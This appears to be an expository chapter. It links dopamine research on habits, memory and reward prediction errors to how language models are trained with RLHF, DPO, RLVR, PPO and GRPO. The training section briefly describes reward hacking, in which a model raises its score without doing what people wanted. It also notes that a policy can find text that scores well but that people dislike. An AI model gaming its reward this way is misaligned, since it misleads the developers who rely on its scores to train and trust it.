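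Drug studies also suggest that dopamine plays some part in model-based control. *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* describes one in which volunteers took either L-DOPA, which the body converts into dopamine, or a placebo. Those on L-DOPA took more account of whether a route was usual or rare. Patients with Parkinson's disease who were off their medication took less account of this than healthy people did, but they took more account of it when they were on medication.

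A person could give the answers in the table's last column without planning ahead, by learning the rule "after a win on blue, choose B". However, *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (2015) provides independent support for the planning interpretation, because it links model-based learning in people to their sensitivity to outcome devaluation.

### Dopamine and neutral events

Brain scans measure blood flow, so they can't establish what dopamine itself does. In 2017 Geoffrey Schoenbaum's laboratory at the US National Institute on Drug Abuse tested whether dopamine could cause rats to learn that one neutral event follows another.

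The experiment used sensory preconditioning. A rat hears or sees cue C followed by cue X, with no food. Later, X comes with food. If the rat then goes to the food cup when C comes on, it must have linked C with X from pairings that took place before either cue was associated with food.

The researchers combined this with blocking. They first taught the rats that another cue, A, led to X. When A and C then came on together before X, control rats already expected X and learned little about C. In other rats, the researchers activated dopamine neurons with light for two seconds at the start of X, and these rats learned that C led to X. They did not learn this about another cue, D, which was paired with A and X in the same way, but with the dopamine pulse two or three minutes too late.

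On a purely value-based account, the pulse could have made C itself valuable. To test this, the researchers used devaluation on ten of the rats. Five became ill right after eating the pellets, and the other five became ill hours away from eating. The first group went to the cup less at C than the second, so the rats apparently expected pellets at C, not just something good. In a second experiment, suppressing dopamine neurons during the change from one neutral cue to the next weakened the link between the two cues.

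A dopamine signal that doesn't differ between food and water could still help rats learn the specific link between C and X. If dopamine strengthens connections between neurons that are active at the time, and those neurons represent C and X, then the senses supply the content and dopamine helps to store it. On this account, dopamine is not the same thing as reward. The result doesn't show that reward can teach neutral facts, because the rats received no reward when they learned the link.

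The method is open to objection because the artificial pulse lasted longer than a typical natural burst, and neutral cues normally evoke weaker bursts than rewards do. Another objection is that dopamine might permit learning or raise attention without signalling an error.

*Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025), from the same laboratory, addressed this by recording natural dopamine release. The researchers presented rats with two pairs of neutral cues. Dopamine responses to all the cues shrank with repetition, as they would if dopamine signalled only novelty, but they shrank faster for the second cue in each pair, which the first cue predicted. When the researchers reversed the order in one group, the response to the cue that had come second returned at once, although that cue was already familiar. When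 they swapped the second cues between the pairs in another group, the responses rose again. The rats had therefore learned which cue followed which. These control groups were small, with five and six rats.

After rats learned that the second cue of one pair predicted food, they searched for food more at that pair's first cue than at the other pair's first cue. Dopamine release did not fit this pattern. It did not differ between the two first cues, although the laboratory's earlier recordings of dopamine neurons had shown a difference. Costa and colleagues suggest that dopamine release does not always match cell firing, which is possible but leaves this part of the account uncertain.

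One interpretation is that dopamine signals errors about several features of an event, only one of which is value. This seems a better reading than the stronger claim in the title of Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020), *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*. A signal that includes value can still explain why dopamine bursts closely match expected reward in many experiments.

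### Habits from repetition

If some dopamine signals train knowledge of the world, the rest may train cached values. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig argue in *Habits without Values* that cached values should not be identified with habits, which on their view come from repetition, whether or not the action was rewarded. Model-free learners choose actions by the future reward they expect, whereas an older tradition in psychology regards a habit as a response that the situation triggers directly, without any estimate of how good the result will be.

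A simple version of the rule gives each action a habit strength H in each state. After the animal acts, the strength of the action it took changes by

ΔH = α(1 − H),

and the strengths of the other actions fall. The bracket is an action prediction error, the difference between what the animal did and how strongly the situation predicted that it would do it. No reward appears in the formula. If a mouse goes left at a high tone, and H was 0.5 with α at 0.2, then H rises to 0.6 whether the mouse gets water or nothing.

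Such a habit would survive devaluation, but so would a cached value or the preferences in an actor-critic learner, so devaluation can't distinguish between these accounts. To do that, an experimenter has to vary repetition and reward separately. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) did this with people in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* and found that more frequent choices during training led to stronger habits at test. These habits had little relation to value-based measures of habit, which suggests that the two kinds of experiment have been measuring different things that are both called habits.

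Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues found a possible teaching signal for such habits in mice (*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, 2025). The mice heard a burst of tones and went to a port on one side if the tones were mostly high and to the other if they were mostly low. Correct choices earned water. In the ventral striatum, dopamine behaved much like a reward prediction error. In the tail of the striatum, at the back, dopamine rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain, and it hardly responded to the water.

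The signal in the tail of the striatum behaved as an action prediction error should, rather than simply recording movement. It shrank as the mice learned the task, even after Greenstreet and colleagues allowed for changes in speed and turning. It was smaller when a mouse repeated its last choice for the same sound, and it grew when white noise replaced a familiar sound before the same movement. Rewards larger or smaller than expected did not change it significantly.

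To test whether the signal drives learning, researchers stimulated dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as mice made choices towards one side. The mice gradually came to favour that side over the session, though a single pulse did not change the choice in progress. The pulses were apparently not rewarding, since mice did not seek out a place where the pulses were delivered. In a free-choice task, mice came to prefer a port that triggered stimulation of the ventral striatum, but not one that triggered stimulation of the tail.

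A system like this cannot discover which actions bring reward. In simulations, a learner with only action prediction errors kept repeating its own random choices and never learned the task. When Greenstreet and colleagues added it to a learner driven by reward prediction errors, the pair learned faster than the reward-driven learner did alone. Reward first made the right action common, and repetition then strengthened it. Results from mice fitted this order. Switching off neurons in the tail of the striatum had little effect early in training, but began to disrupt choices consistently once the mice were right more than about 65 per cent of the time.

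So reward can be necessary for building a habit even if the habit stores no value. Reward determines which action the animal repeats, and the repetition forms the habit. This also partly protects habits from short runs of bad luck. Greenstreet and colleagues cite work on the matching brain region in primates, where learned responses to particular stimuli lasted more than 100 days without reinforcement.

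The connection with habits still depends partly on models. The mice kept earning water for correct choices, so their performance doesn't show that they would have persisted after the water lost its value. A devaluation test late in training, with the tail active in some mice and silenced in others, would test the connection more directly. Other laboratories have found that dopamine in this region responds to threats such as puffs of air and loud sounds. Greenstreet and colleagues also saw threat responses in their mice, and they suggest that two groups of dopamine neurons may send separate signals there, one about actions and the other about threats.

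## Reward and memory for facts and events in the brain

Brain damage can impair one kind of memory and spare another, even when healthy people use the two together. Amnesia like H.M.'s usually follows damage to the hippocampus, deep in the temporal lobe, or to the regions around it. Parkinson's disease kills midbrain dopamine neurons, depriving the striatum of dopamine. If reward-driven habits and memory for facts depend on separate systems, amnesic patients should still learn habits and Parkinson's patients should still learn facts.

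### Forecasting the weather

Researchers have often tested this with a forecasting game. *What Is the Weather Prediction Task Good for?* describes the standard version. On each trial the player sees one, two or three of four tarot cards, predicts sunshine or rain, and finds out whether the prediction was right. One card goes with rain on 75 per cent of its trials and another with sun on 75 per cent. The other two are less reliable, at 57 per cent. Since even the best cards are often wrong, remembering a single trial clearly is little help, and the player has to rely on a tendency built up over many trials, which is what a habit is supposed to be.

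Knowlton, Mangels and Squire (1996), in *A neostriatal habit learning system in humans*, gave a task of this kind to amnesic patients and to Parkinson's patients without dementia. The amnesic patients learned it normally but remembered very little about the session, while the Parkinson's patients remembered the session well but failed to learn the forecasts. Amnesic patients typically improve on such tasks at the same rate as healthy people, from 50 per cent correct (chance) to about 65 per cent over 50 trials.

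This pattern, called a double dissociation, is better evidence than a failure by one group, because difficulty can't easily explain opposite failures in two groups. If the amnesic patients had been the only group to fail, the memory questions might simply have been harder than the forecasts.

In 1996 Mark Packard and James McGaugh found both kinds of memory in the same rats. They trained the rats in a cross-shaped maze, always starting from the same arm and always with food in the same side arm. A rat could learn either where the food was or which way to turn. To find out which it had learned, they started it from the opposite arm, where the same turn led away from the food's usual place. On day 8 most rats went to the usual place, but on day 16, after another week of training, most made the usual turn.

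Before each test, Packard and McGaugh injected some of the rats with a local anaesthetic. When they silenced the hippocampus on day 8, the rats no longer preferred the place. When they silenced the caudate nucleus, which is part of the striatum, on day 16, the rats stopped making the turn and went to the place again. So these rats still knew where the food was, although rats with a working caudate had stopped acting on that knowledge. The rats had received the same food in the same arm while learning both the place and the turn.

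Peter Bayley, Jennifer Frascino and Larry Squire (2005) used trial and error to teach two severely amnesic patients which object was correct in each of eight pairs. The correct object in a pair was always the same, and the patients saw each pair five times a day. Healthy people memorise the correct objects and reach about 90 per cent within a day or two. The patients, who had extensive damage to the medial temporal lobes, where the hippocampus lies, needed many weeks. When they then saw all 16 objects together and had to pick out the correct ones, they failed. They could use what they had learned only when the objects were presented in the usual way.

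### Doubts about the dissociation

*Effect of emotion on hippocampal-dependent associative binding* describes amnesic patients' learning in the weather task as normal "at least during the first 50 trials", after which healthy people can benefit from what they consciously remember. But some amnesic patients, whose brains had been starved of oxygen, did worse than healthy people from the start and seemed to rely on simpler strategies. Damage to the hippocampus can also impair feedback learning when the right answer depends on a combination of cues, according to *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology*.

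*Learning strategies in amnesia* (2008) analysed learning in finer detail and also found that amnesic patients learned the weather task as healthy people did. But the patients had good explicit knowledge of how the task worked. A patient can notice during a session that the card with the squares usually means rain, even if they later forget the session. Their forecasts would then not be evidence of learning without awareness.

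Price, in *Cortico-striatal contributions to category learning*, also raised doubts about the weather task. She found that healthy older adults did poorly on it too, so poor performance isn't specific to Parkinson's disease. Only the patients did poorly on a second task, which requires combining features by a rule that is hard to put into words. Price concluded that the weather task depends on explicit thinking and that the second task is the better test of implicit learning.

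Li, Fu and colleagues (2016), in *Paired-Associate and Feedback-Based Weather Prediction Tasks Support Multiple Category Learning Systems*, offer some evidence for the original interpretation. When they shortened the training time from 7 seconds to 3, people who learned by seeing the cards and the weather together became less accurate, but people who learned from feedback did not. Both groups gained less explicit knowledge. So at least some of the forecasting that people learn from feedback doesn't seem to need explicit knowledge.

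Some patients' amnesia also leaves them little chance to carry an explicit strategy from one session to the next. *Emotion-based learning* describes a man, SL, who played a card game with complicated wins and losses once a week for three weeks. He did about as well as healthy people, even though the experimenters changed the pattern of payoffs between sessions and he couldn't recall the earlier sessions or recognise the examiner. Not every amnesic patient does this well, and SL may be a rare case.

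Parkinson's disease can impair goal-directed learning as well as habits. *Impaired Formation and Expression of Goal-Directed and Habitual Control in Parkinson’s Disease* found that 20 patients also had trouble learning associations that people acquire mainly through goal-directed control. *Advanced Parkinson's disease effect on goal-directed and habitual processes* used a task with pictures and joystick movements, and separated the errors before a patient's first correct response from those after it. The disease slowed both phases of learning, but only the later, more habitual deficit grew with the severity of the disease. Both results fit the evidence from rats that dopamine contributes to learning about the world as well as to habits. The damage in the two groups of patients does affect memory differently, but the labels "habit" and "fact" describe the differences only roughly.

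### Guessing, watching and waiting

The weather task could be hard for Parkinson's patients because its outcomes are uncertain or because they have to learn from feedback. Shohamy, Myers and colleagues (2004) separated these two difficulties in *Cortico-striatal contributions to feedback-based learning*. They replaced the tarot cards with a Mr Potato Head toy that bought ice cream. A customer in a hat wanted vanilla 80 per cent of the time, and customers with a moustache, glasses or a bow tie wanted it 60, 40 and 20 per cent respectively.

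In the feedback version, people guessed each customer's flavour for 200 trials. When they guessed right, they saw the word "Correct" and heard coins drop into a tip jar. In the observation version, they watched 100 customers already holding their ice cream, then predicted the flavour for 42 more without feedback. The uncertainty was the same in both versions. For example, about 17 of the 19 customers who wore only a hat wanted vanilla. Anyone who always gave the likelier answer would still have been wrong on about 17 per cent of the feedback trials.

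Parkinson's patients did worse than healthy people when they had to guess and got feedback, but about as well when they watched. In the feedback version, half of the healthy people responded as if they had used all four features, compared with 16 per cent of the patients. Most of the patients seemed to have learned only what each feature meant on its own, and to have guessed when features conflicted.

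The samples were small. Shohamy and colleagues tested 28 patients and 28 healthy people, but left out the nine patients who didn't reach 60 per cent correct and nine of the healthy people. The patients were also taking L-DOPA, which may overdose parts of the brain that the disease has spared. And the versions differed in several ways at once, because only the guessers had to choose, press a key for a flavour and collect tips.

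In the feedback version, the customer appeared on the screen after each guess, right or wrong, holding the ice cream he wanted. The patients who guessed therefore saw the answer as clearly as the patients who watched, yet they learned less from it. Shohamy and colleagues suggest that patients couldn't switch from learning by feedback to learning by observation while feedback was available. If so, another possible explanation of the double dissociation is that Parkinson's patients remembered the session because they had observed it and failed at the forecasts because those depended on feedback.

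Karin Foerde and Daphna Shohamy (2011) found that delaying feedback can change which brain system learns from it. Volunteers learned by trial and error which flower each of several butterflies preferred, and the feedback came either immediately or a few seconds later. Brain scans linked immediate feedback to the striatum and delayed feedback to the hippocampus. Parkinson's patients learned poorly from immediate feedback but normally from delayed feedback. Two years later, Foerde, Shohamy and their colleagues found that patients with damage to the medial temporal lobes learned poorly only from delayed feedback.

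A likely reason is that dopamine can strengthen a connection in the striatum only for a very short time after the neurons have fired. If the feedback comes later, the learner needs a memory of the butterfly and the choice to connect them with the outcome. The feedback is the word "correct" or "incorrect" whether it comes immediately or late, so we can't tell from the type of teaching signal which memory system will use it.

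### Dopamine in the hippocampus

If the hippocampus can learn from feedback, rewards may also influence memory for facts and events. John Lisman and Anthony Grace described a possible route in 2005. In their account, the hippocampus compares incoming information with predictions based on past experience. When something is new or unexpected, the hippocampus sends a signal through the nucleus accumbens to the dopamine neurons of the midbrain, which also receive information about motivation. Those neurons then release dopamine in the hippocampus, where it boosts long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of a connection between neurons that have been active together.

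Such a loop would let the brain keep some experiences and drop others without the dopamine neurons having any record of them. If the brain works this way, the hippocampus should still form a memory without dopamine, but the memory should fade sooner. Bethus, Tse and Morris tested this in 2010 with rats that learned which flavour of food went with which place. When they blocked dopamine receptors in the hippocampus during learning, the rats could still find the right place half an hour later, but did poorly the next day.

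The evidence in people is less direct. Alison Adcock and colleagues (2006) offered volunteers in a brain scanner $5 for remembering some scenes and 10 cents for remembering others, and announced the sum before each scene appeared. The next day the volunteers remembered more of the $5 scenes. They were more likely to remember a $5 scene if the midbrain, nucleus accumbens and hippocampus had been active just before it appeared. This activity can't have represented the scene, because the volunteers hadn't seen it yet.

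The volunteers knew how much they could earn for each scene, so they may have tried harder to remember the $5 ones. Bialleck, Schaal and colleagues (2011), in *Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Activation Is Associated with Memory Formation for Predictable Rewards*, removed that incentive. They paid people for comparing numbers quickly and gave no warning of a memory test. Each trial began with a new photograph. In some blocks, the photograph's category, such as clothes or pets, indicated whether the number task would pay 40 cents or nothing. In other blocks, the category did not predict the reward. People later recognised more of the photographs that had predicted a reward than of those followed by an unpredictable reward. Extra attention could still explain this result, since people may look more closely at a picture that predicts money.

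### Word pairs with a fixed prediction error

Anticipating a reward differs from being surprised by one. To test whether the reward prediction error itself affects memory for facts, an experimenter must know the size of the error on each trial and use facts that people can learn in one exposure. De Loof, Ergo and colleagues (2018) met both requirements with a vocabulary task in *Signed reward prediction errors drive declarative learning*.

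Forty students at Ghent University saw 60 Dutch words, one at a time, each with four Swahili words below it. After four seconds, frames appeared around one, two or four of the Swahili words, and the student picked the translation from the framed ones. The screen then showed the Dutch word and its supposed translation for five seconds, with a green frame and the sound of tumbling money if the student had been right, or a red frame and a buzz if not. Each right answer earned €0.28.

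In fact, the computer had settled the result of every trial in advance. If it was to be a win, whatever the student picked became the translation. A student who picked "kito" for the Dutch word "worm" could be told that this was correct, although *kito* means a jewel. All students won on 35 trials, and the chance of winning on each trial depended only on the number of frames. The error is the reward received, 1 or 0, minus that chance:

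| Framed words | Chance of a reward | Error after a reward | Error after no reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | (never happened) |
| 2 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |

De Loof and colleagues wanted to distinguish two accounts of how surprise affects memory. In the first, any surprise helps, so memory depends on the unsigned error, which is the error's size regardless of direction. In the second, only pleasant surprises help and disappointments hurt, so memory depends on the signed error. Both accounts predict that memory after a reward should be best with four frames. The predictions differ after no reward, when the disappointment is larger with two frames (−0.5) than with four (−0.25). The unsigned account then predicts better memory with two frames, and the signed account predicts better memory with four.

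The students then took a recognition test, half of them the same day and the other half the next day. They chose from all four Swahili words, so guessing would give 25 per cent. The same-day group averaged 67.4 per cent and the next-day group 50.7 per cent. Scores were on average 8.9 percentage points higher after a reward. They also rose with the number of frames, even on unrewarded trials, as the signed account predicts. Larger positive prediction errors went with greater confidence, but only in correct answers.

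More time with the words doesn't explain the result. The students spent 2.9 seconds on the word when there was one frame and 1.2 seconds per word when there were four. A second experiment with 40 new students used pictures instead of the Dutch words and found the same pattern with smaller differences.

The design has a weakness, though. The signed error is the reward minus the chance of it, so it rises whenever someone is right and whenever there are more words to choose from. If being right and choosing from more words helped memory for two separate reasons, the results would look the same without any brain signal that subtracts the chance of reward from the reward. Both reasons are plausible. On a winning trial, the student picked the correct translation, so remembering the pick is enough to pass the test, whereas on a losing trial remembering the pick leads to a wrong answer. Choosing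 among four words may also make people think harder about them, even if it gives each word less time.

A later brain-scanning experiment makes the subtraction more believable. It used a similar task with famous faces and Swahili village names, and error signals in the ventral striatum at the moment of feedback predicted memory, according to *Failure to modulate reward prediction errors in declarative learning* (Ergo, De Loof and colleagues, 2020). That paper's own experiment repeated the vocabulary lesson with 76 people and found the signed effect again.

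They also tried to find out how the error affects memory. They suspected that it works through brain rhythms of about six cycles a second, so they passed a weak current at that frequency through the scalps of half the participants for nearly 17 minutes. The other half got 40 seconds of it as a sham treatment. The current changed neither memory nor the error's effect on it, and a Bayesian analysis favoured no effect. This result is at least as much evidence against the stimulation method as against the theory about rhythms.

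### Good surprises and bad surprises

Other experiments have found that bad surprises also help memory. In 2018 Nina Rouhani, Kenneth Norman and Yael Niv had volunteers learn the average worth of different categories of scene. On each trial, volunteers saw a new scene and its reward, and rewards varied more around the average in some categories than in others. People later recognised a scene better if its reward had been much higher or lower than they expected. Larger prediction errors also made people revise their estimates of worth faster. But how fast people learned about rewards didn't predict how well they recognised the scenes, so Rouhani and colleagues concluded that prediction errors probably affect values and memories of events through separate mechanisms.

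*Knowledge acquisition is governed by striatal prediction errors* (Pine, Sadeh and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment closer to school learning. Participants read a long text on the Falklands War, which they knew little about. Two days later they answered questions on it, rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, and then saw the correct answer as a quotation from the text. A week later they took the same test without warning. No answer earned money. Pine and colleagues calculated the prediction error from confidence alone. For example, a wrong answer that someone had been 80 per cent sure of gave an error of −80.

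A week later, people correctly answered 55.4 per cent of the questions they had first got wrong with high confidence, compared with 20.7 per cent of those they had left unanswered or got wrong with no confidence. The larger the negative error, the better they learned the correction, which is the opposite of what the signed account predicts. A multiple-choice version in a brain scanner gave a similar result, and activity in the ventral striatum followed the signed error from trial to trial.

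One might object that people are confident about topics they know well, and that knowing a topic well makes corrections easier to remember. The objection has some merit because the experimenters did not control which answers participants were confident about.

*The effect of prediction error on episodic memory encoding* (Pupillo, Ortiz-Tudela and colleagues, 2023) used no money either, but its results were closer to the signed account. Participants first learned which categories of object usually followed particular scenes. They then kept guessing the category as new objects appeared, and later took a surprise memory test on those objects. After a correct guess, participants remembered less expected objects better than more expected ones, but after a wrong guess this pattern reversed.

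Suppose one scene leads to the same category 90 per cent of the time, and another leads to each of two categories half the time. After a correct guess, the surprise is about 0.1 for the first scene and 0.5 for the second. After a wrong guess, it is 0.9 for the first and 0.5 for the second. In both cases, memory is better for items that follow the second scene. People who were sure they would see a tool but saw a hat were especially likely to forget the hat.

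That result seems to contradict the Falklands experiment, where people learned most after being sure and wrong, perhaps because the two tested different memories. In the Falklands experiment, the surprising material was the answer to a question the person had just tried to answer, and it replaced a mistaken belief. The hat did not correct a mistake, since the scene would still usually lead to a tool. The Ghent students had no beliefs about Swahili for feedback to correct, and a disappointment reflected their luck more than their knowledge. A wrong belief could plausibly make its correction more memorable even if bad luck has no such effect, but no experiment described here varied both.

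In 2021 Rouhani and Niv reported that signed and unsigned reward prediction errors both improved memory in the same set of experiments. They suggested that the signed error acts through dopamine and the unsigned error through the locus coeruleus, a small brainstem nucleus that releases noradrenaline. If so, which effect an experiment finds would depend on how strongly its rewards and surprises engage each system.

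Neither account covers every result. Bialleck and colleagues also showed a face with each outcome in their number task. Both accounts predict better memory for the faces that came with unpredictable rewards, and the ventral striatum did respond more to the less predictable outcomes. Yet the 15 participants they analysed remembered those faces worse than the ones that came with predictable outcomes. People may have been busy looking for a rule that didn't exist in the unpredictable blocks. In 2014, Elliott Wimmer and colleagues found that forming a memory of an event interfered with learning from its reward and was associated with smaller prediction errors in the striatum. Pine and colleagues note that when a reward merely accompanies a picture, its effect on memory is typically weak and doesn't grow with the size of the reward.

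### Where the content came from

In the vocabulary lesson, the screen showed each Dutch word beside its translation for five seconds, whether the student had won or lost. The reward prediction error after a surprising win was +0.75 for both "kito" and "punda", so the student can't have learned from it which word to remember. The same is true of the scenes and their rewards, and of the quotations about the Falklands. People saw the fact or the picture, and the error influenced how well they remembered it.

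The simplest explanation is that dopamine strengthens connections between the neurons that represent "worm" and "kito". The same mechanism may explain how a dopamine pulse helped rats link two neutral cues, although here the connections would be in the hippocampus. In the experiment with blocked dopamine receptors, rats formed the memory and then lost it, which supports this explanation. Attention probably also contributes in people. The Ghent students who took the test on the same day were already more confident of correct answers that had followed better surprises, and a process that is supposed to protect memories from fading overnight would be unlikely to have an effect so soon.

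People may still be able to learn a fact from reward. When a student picked the wrong one of two framed words, the buzz alone would have identified the other as the translation. The experimenters showed the translation anyway, so we can't tell from their results whether the students would have worked it out and remembered it.

Pine and colleagues also tested what happens when the feedback is false. For some questions that participants had answered correctly with a confidence of 70 or less, the feedback gave an invented answer instead. If a larger error makes people store more of what they see, they should adopt the false answer more often when they had been more confident in the correct one. A week later, as predicted, participants gave the false answer to 32 per cent of these questions if their confidence had been low, and to 51.6 per cent if it had been moderate.

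## How language models are trained with reward

During reward training, a language model usually receives only a score for its own answer, whereas the Ghent students saw the right translation after every guess. Whatever the model can write at the start of this training comes from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning.

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this starting point with Llama 3.1 405B, a pretrained model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the day of the week on which 2009 began. The Allen Institute for AI trained the same model further to make Tülu 3 405B, which replied in two sentences, naming Bush and giving the dates of his two terms. Both models produced the right name, but the further training,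 only part of which used reward, had taught the second one to answer the question and stop.

### Learning from human comparisons

Nobody has a formula for scoring how helpful a reply is. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a badly chosen formula can lead to reward hacking, in which the learner raises its score without doing what people wanted. People can judge replies, but *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that their ratings are costly, slow and inconsistent. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) therefore collects a limited number of human judgements and trains a second model to predict them.

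In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained programs on tasks such as video games by having people compare short clips of the programs' behaviour. A network learned to predict people's choices, and the program learned to maximise the predicted reward. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to a general-purpose language model, InstructGPT. They used roughly 10,000 example answers for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for human comparisons and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. OpenAI trained the first ChatGPT in nearly the same way.

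After supervised fine-tuning, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and a human rater says which is best. Suppose a user is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One answer tells the user to stop overthinking it, and another sympathises and suggests a quick practice run. The rater picks the second, without having to write an ideal answer.

The reward model is usually a language model with an extra output that gives a single number, r, for a prompt and an answer. Developers assume that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

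P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training reduces the loss

loss = −ln σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer)).

If the preferred answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the model assigns the rater's choice a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is larger. Adding 10 to every score would not change the probabilities or losses, so a score is meaningful only relative to those of other answers to the same prompt.

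The language model then practises on new prompts, and the reward model scores its answers. Developers call the language model the policy at this stage, because it gives the probability π(y|x) of writing answer y to prompt x. They train it to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β ln [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before the reinforcement learning. The average of the logarithm is called the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and it measures how far the policy has drifted from its starting point. An answer that has become twice as probable costs 0.69β. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates what people want. A policy that drifts far enough can find text that scores well and that people would dislike.

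The policy that maximises this average has a simple form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting model answers "Paris" with probability 0.6 and "Lyon" with probability 0.4, and the rewards are 1 and 0. If β is 1, the best policy says "Paris" 80 per cent of the time, and if β is 0.5, 92 per cent. Reward reweights the answers that the starting model already gives, and an answer with a probability of zero would stay at zero whatever its reward. Real models give every string of tokens some tiny probability, but a tiny probability needs a very large reward or a very weak penalty to become a likely one.

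*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) points out that nobody can compute these averages exactly, because there are too many possible prompts and answers. Developers estimate them from samples instead. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids this by training the language model directly on the human comparisons. This training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the starting model. DPO needs no separate reward model, and in its basic form the language model writes no new answers during training.

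### Automatic checks and current practice

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. For example, a model asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20 writes out its working and a final answer. The program compares the final answer with the correct one, 77, which the developer has stored in a file, and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The model is never shown the stored answer. If the task is to write code, the program runs the code on test cases.

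Lambert was part of the group that coined the term RLVR for Tülu 3, which used the method on only about 10,000 prompts. RLVR became a central part of training with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, reasoning models that write out long working before they answer. It can return to the same questions hundreds or thousands of times, whereas supervised fine-tuning usually goes through its data once or twice.

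Many developers of reasoning models have dropped the drift penalty, because a checking program is harder to exploit than a reward model. The policy may stay fairly close to its starting point anyway. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which models trained by reinforcement learning drifted less, and forgot less of what they could do before, than models that reached the same skill through supervised fine-tuning. The researchers attributed this to the reinforcement learners training on their own text, which was already fairly probable for them.

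Companies now combine these methods in long sequences. For R1, DeepSeek began with supervised examples of reasoning, ran RLVR until the scores levelled off, and used the resulting model to generate some 800,000 examples for another round of supervised fine-tuning. A last round of reinforcement learning used both automatic checks and reward models. By 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models, such as for mathematics or coding, and then combining them by distillation. A single student model writes answers and is corrected towards the specialists' probabilities for each token. Kimi K3 had nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 more than ten.

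A released model may therefore have learned much of its skill from token-by-token correction, even if its teacher models learned that skill from reward. To isolate the effect of reward, researchers need copies of the model saved just before and just after a reward stage.

### The policy gradient

The training step in both RLHF and RLVR is a version of one formula:

change in θ ∝ A × ∇ ln π(y|x).

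Here θ is the model's weights, and ∇ ln π(y|x) is the direction in which to move them to make the sampled answer y more probable. A is the advantage, which measures how much better the answer scored than expected. The step raises the probability of the sampled answer in proportion to its advantage, or lowers it if the advantage is negative. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same formula, but A is fixed at 1 and y comes from the developer's examples.

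The formula comes from differentiating the average reward with respect to the weights. The average reward is the sum of π(y|x)r(y) over all answers y. Its gradient is the sum of r(y)∇π(y|x), which equals the sum of π(y|x) × r(y)∇ ln π(y|x), because ∇ ln π is ∇π divided by π. This last sum is an average over the model's own answers, so a developer can estimate it from a few samples and needs only their scores from the checker.

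Subtracting a baseline b from every reward r makes the estimates less noisy. It leaves their average direction unchanged because the probabilities always add up to 1, so the extra terms cancel. Ronald Williams named this method REINFORCE in 1992 and called r − b the "offset reinforcement".

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France, answers with the single token "Lyon", and gets a negative advantage. The training step lowers the score of "Lyon" and raises the score of every other token in proportion to the probability it already had. If the model gave "Marseille" a higher probability than "Paris", the score of "Marseille" rises more.

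### PPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, gets its baseline from a learned value function. This is usually another copy of the language model, trained to predict at each token how much reward is still to come. Developers normally don't discount future reward, and the score arrives only at the end of the answer, so the TD error at any token before the last is the next prediction minus the current one, less any drift penalty for that token.

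In an illustration of Lambert's, the predictions at six successive points are 0.45, 0.55, 0.62, 0.68, 0.71 and 0.73, and the final reward is 0.73. The TD errors are therefore 0.10, 0.07, 0.06, 0.03, 0.02 and 0. PPO usually combines them into an advantage for each token:

A(t) = δ(t) + λδ(t+1) + λ²δ(t+2) + …

This λ is a number between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the λ in the Rescorla-Wagner rule. At the first point, the advantage is 0.10 if λ is 0, about 0.26 at the common setting of 0.95, and 0.28 if λ is 1. When λ is 1, the advantage is the final reward minus the first prediction, because the predictions in between cancel out.

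The value function, or critic, also needs training. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the temporal-difference (TD) rule as the usual way to train it. Some versions of PPO train it on the final reward instead.

PPO also limits how far the policy can move on one batch of answers. With a typical limit of 20 per cent, a token with a positive advantage and an initial probability of 0.10 stops contributing to the update once its probability reaches 0.12. Many language-model runs take only one step per batch, and in those runs the limit has no effect.

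### GRPO

A second large network takes up a lot of memory, and researchers have not settled on a good way to train it. In 2024 DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does without one. The model writes a group of answers, or rollouts, to the same prompt, and the advantage of each is

A = (its reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

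Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
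| 0 | (none) | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | (none) |

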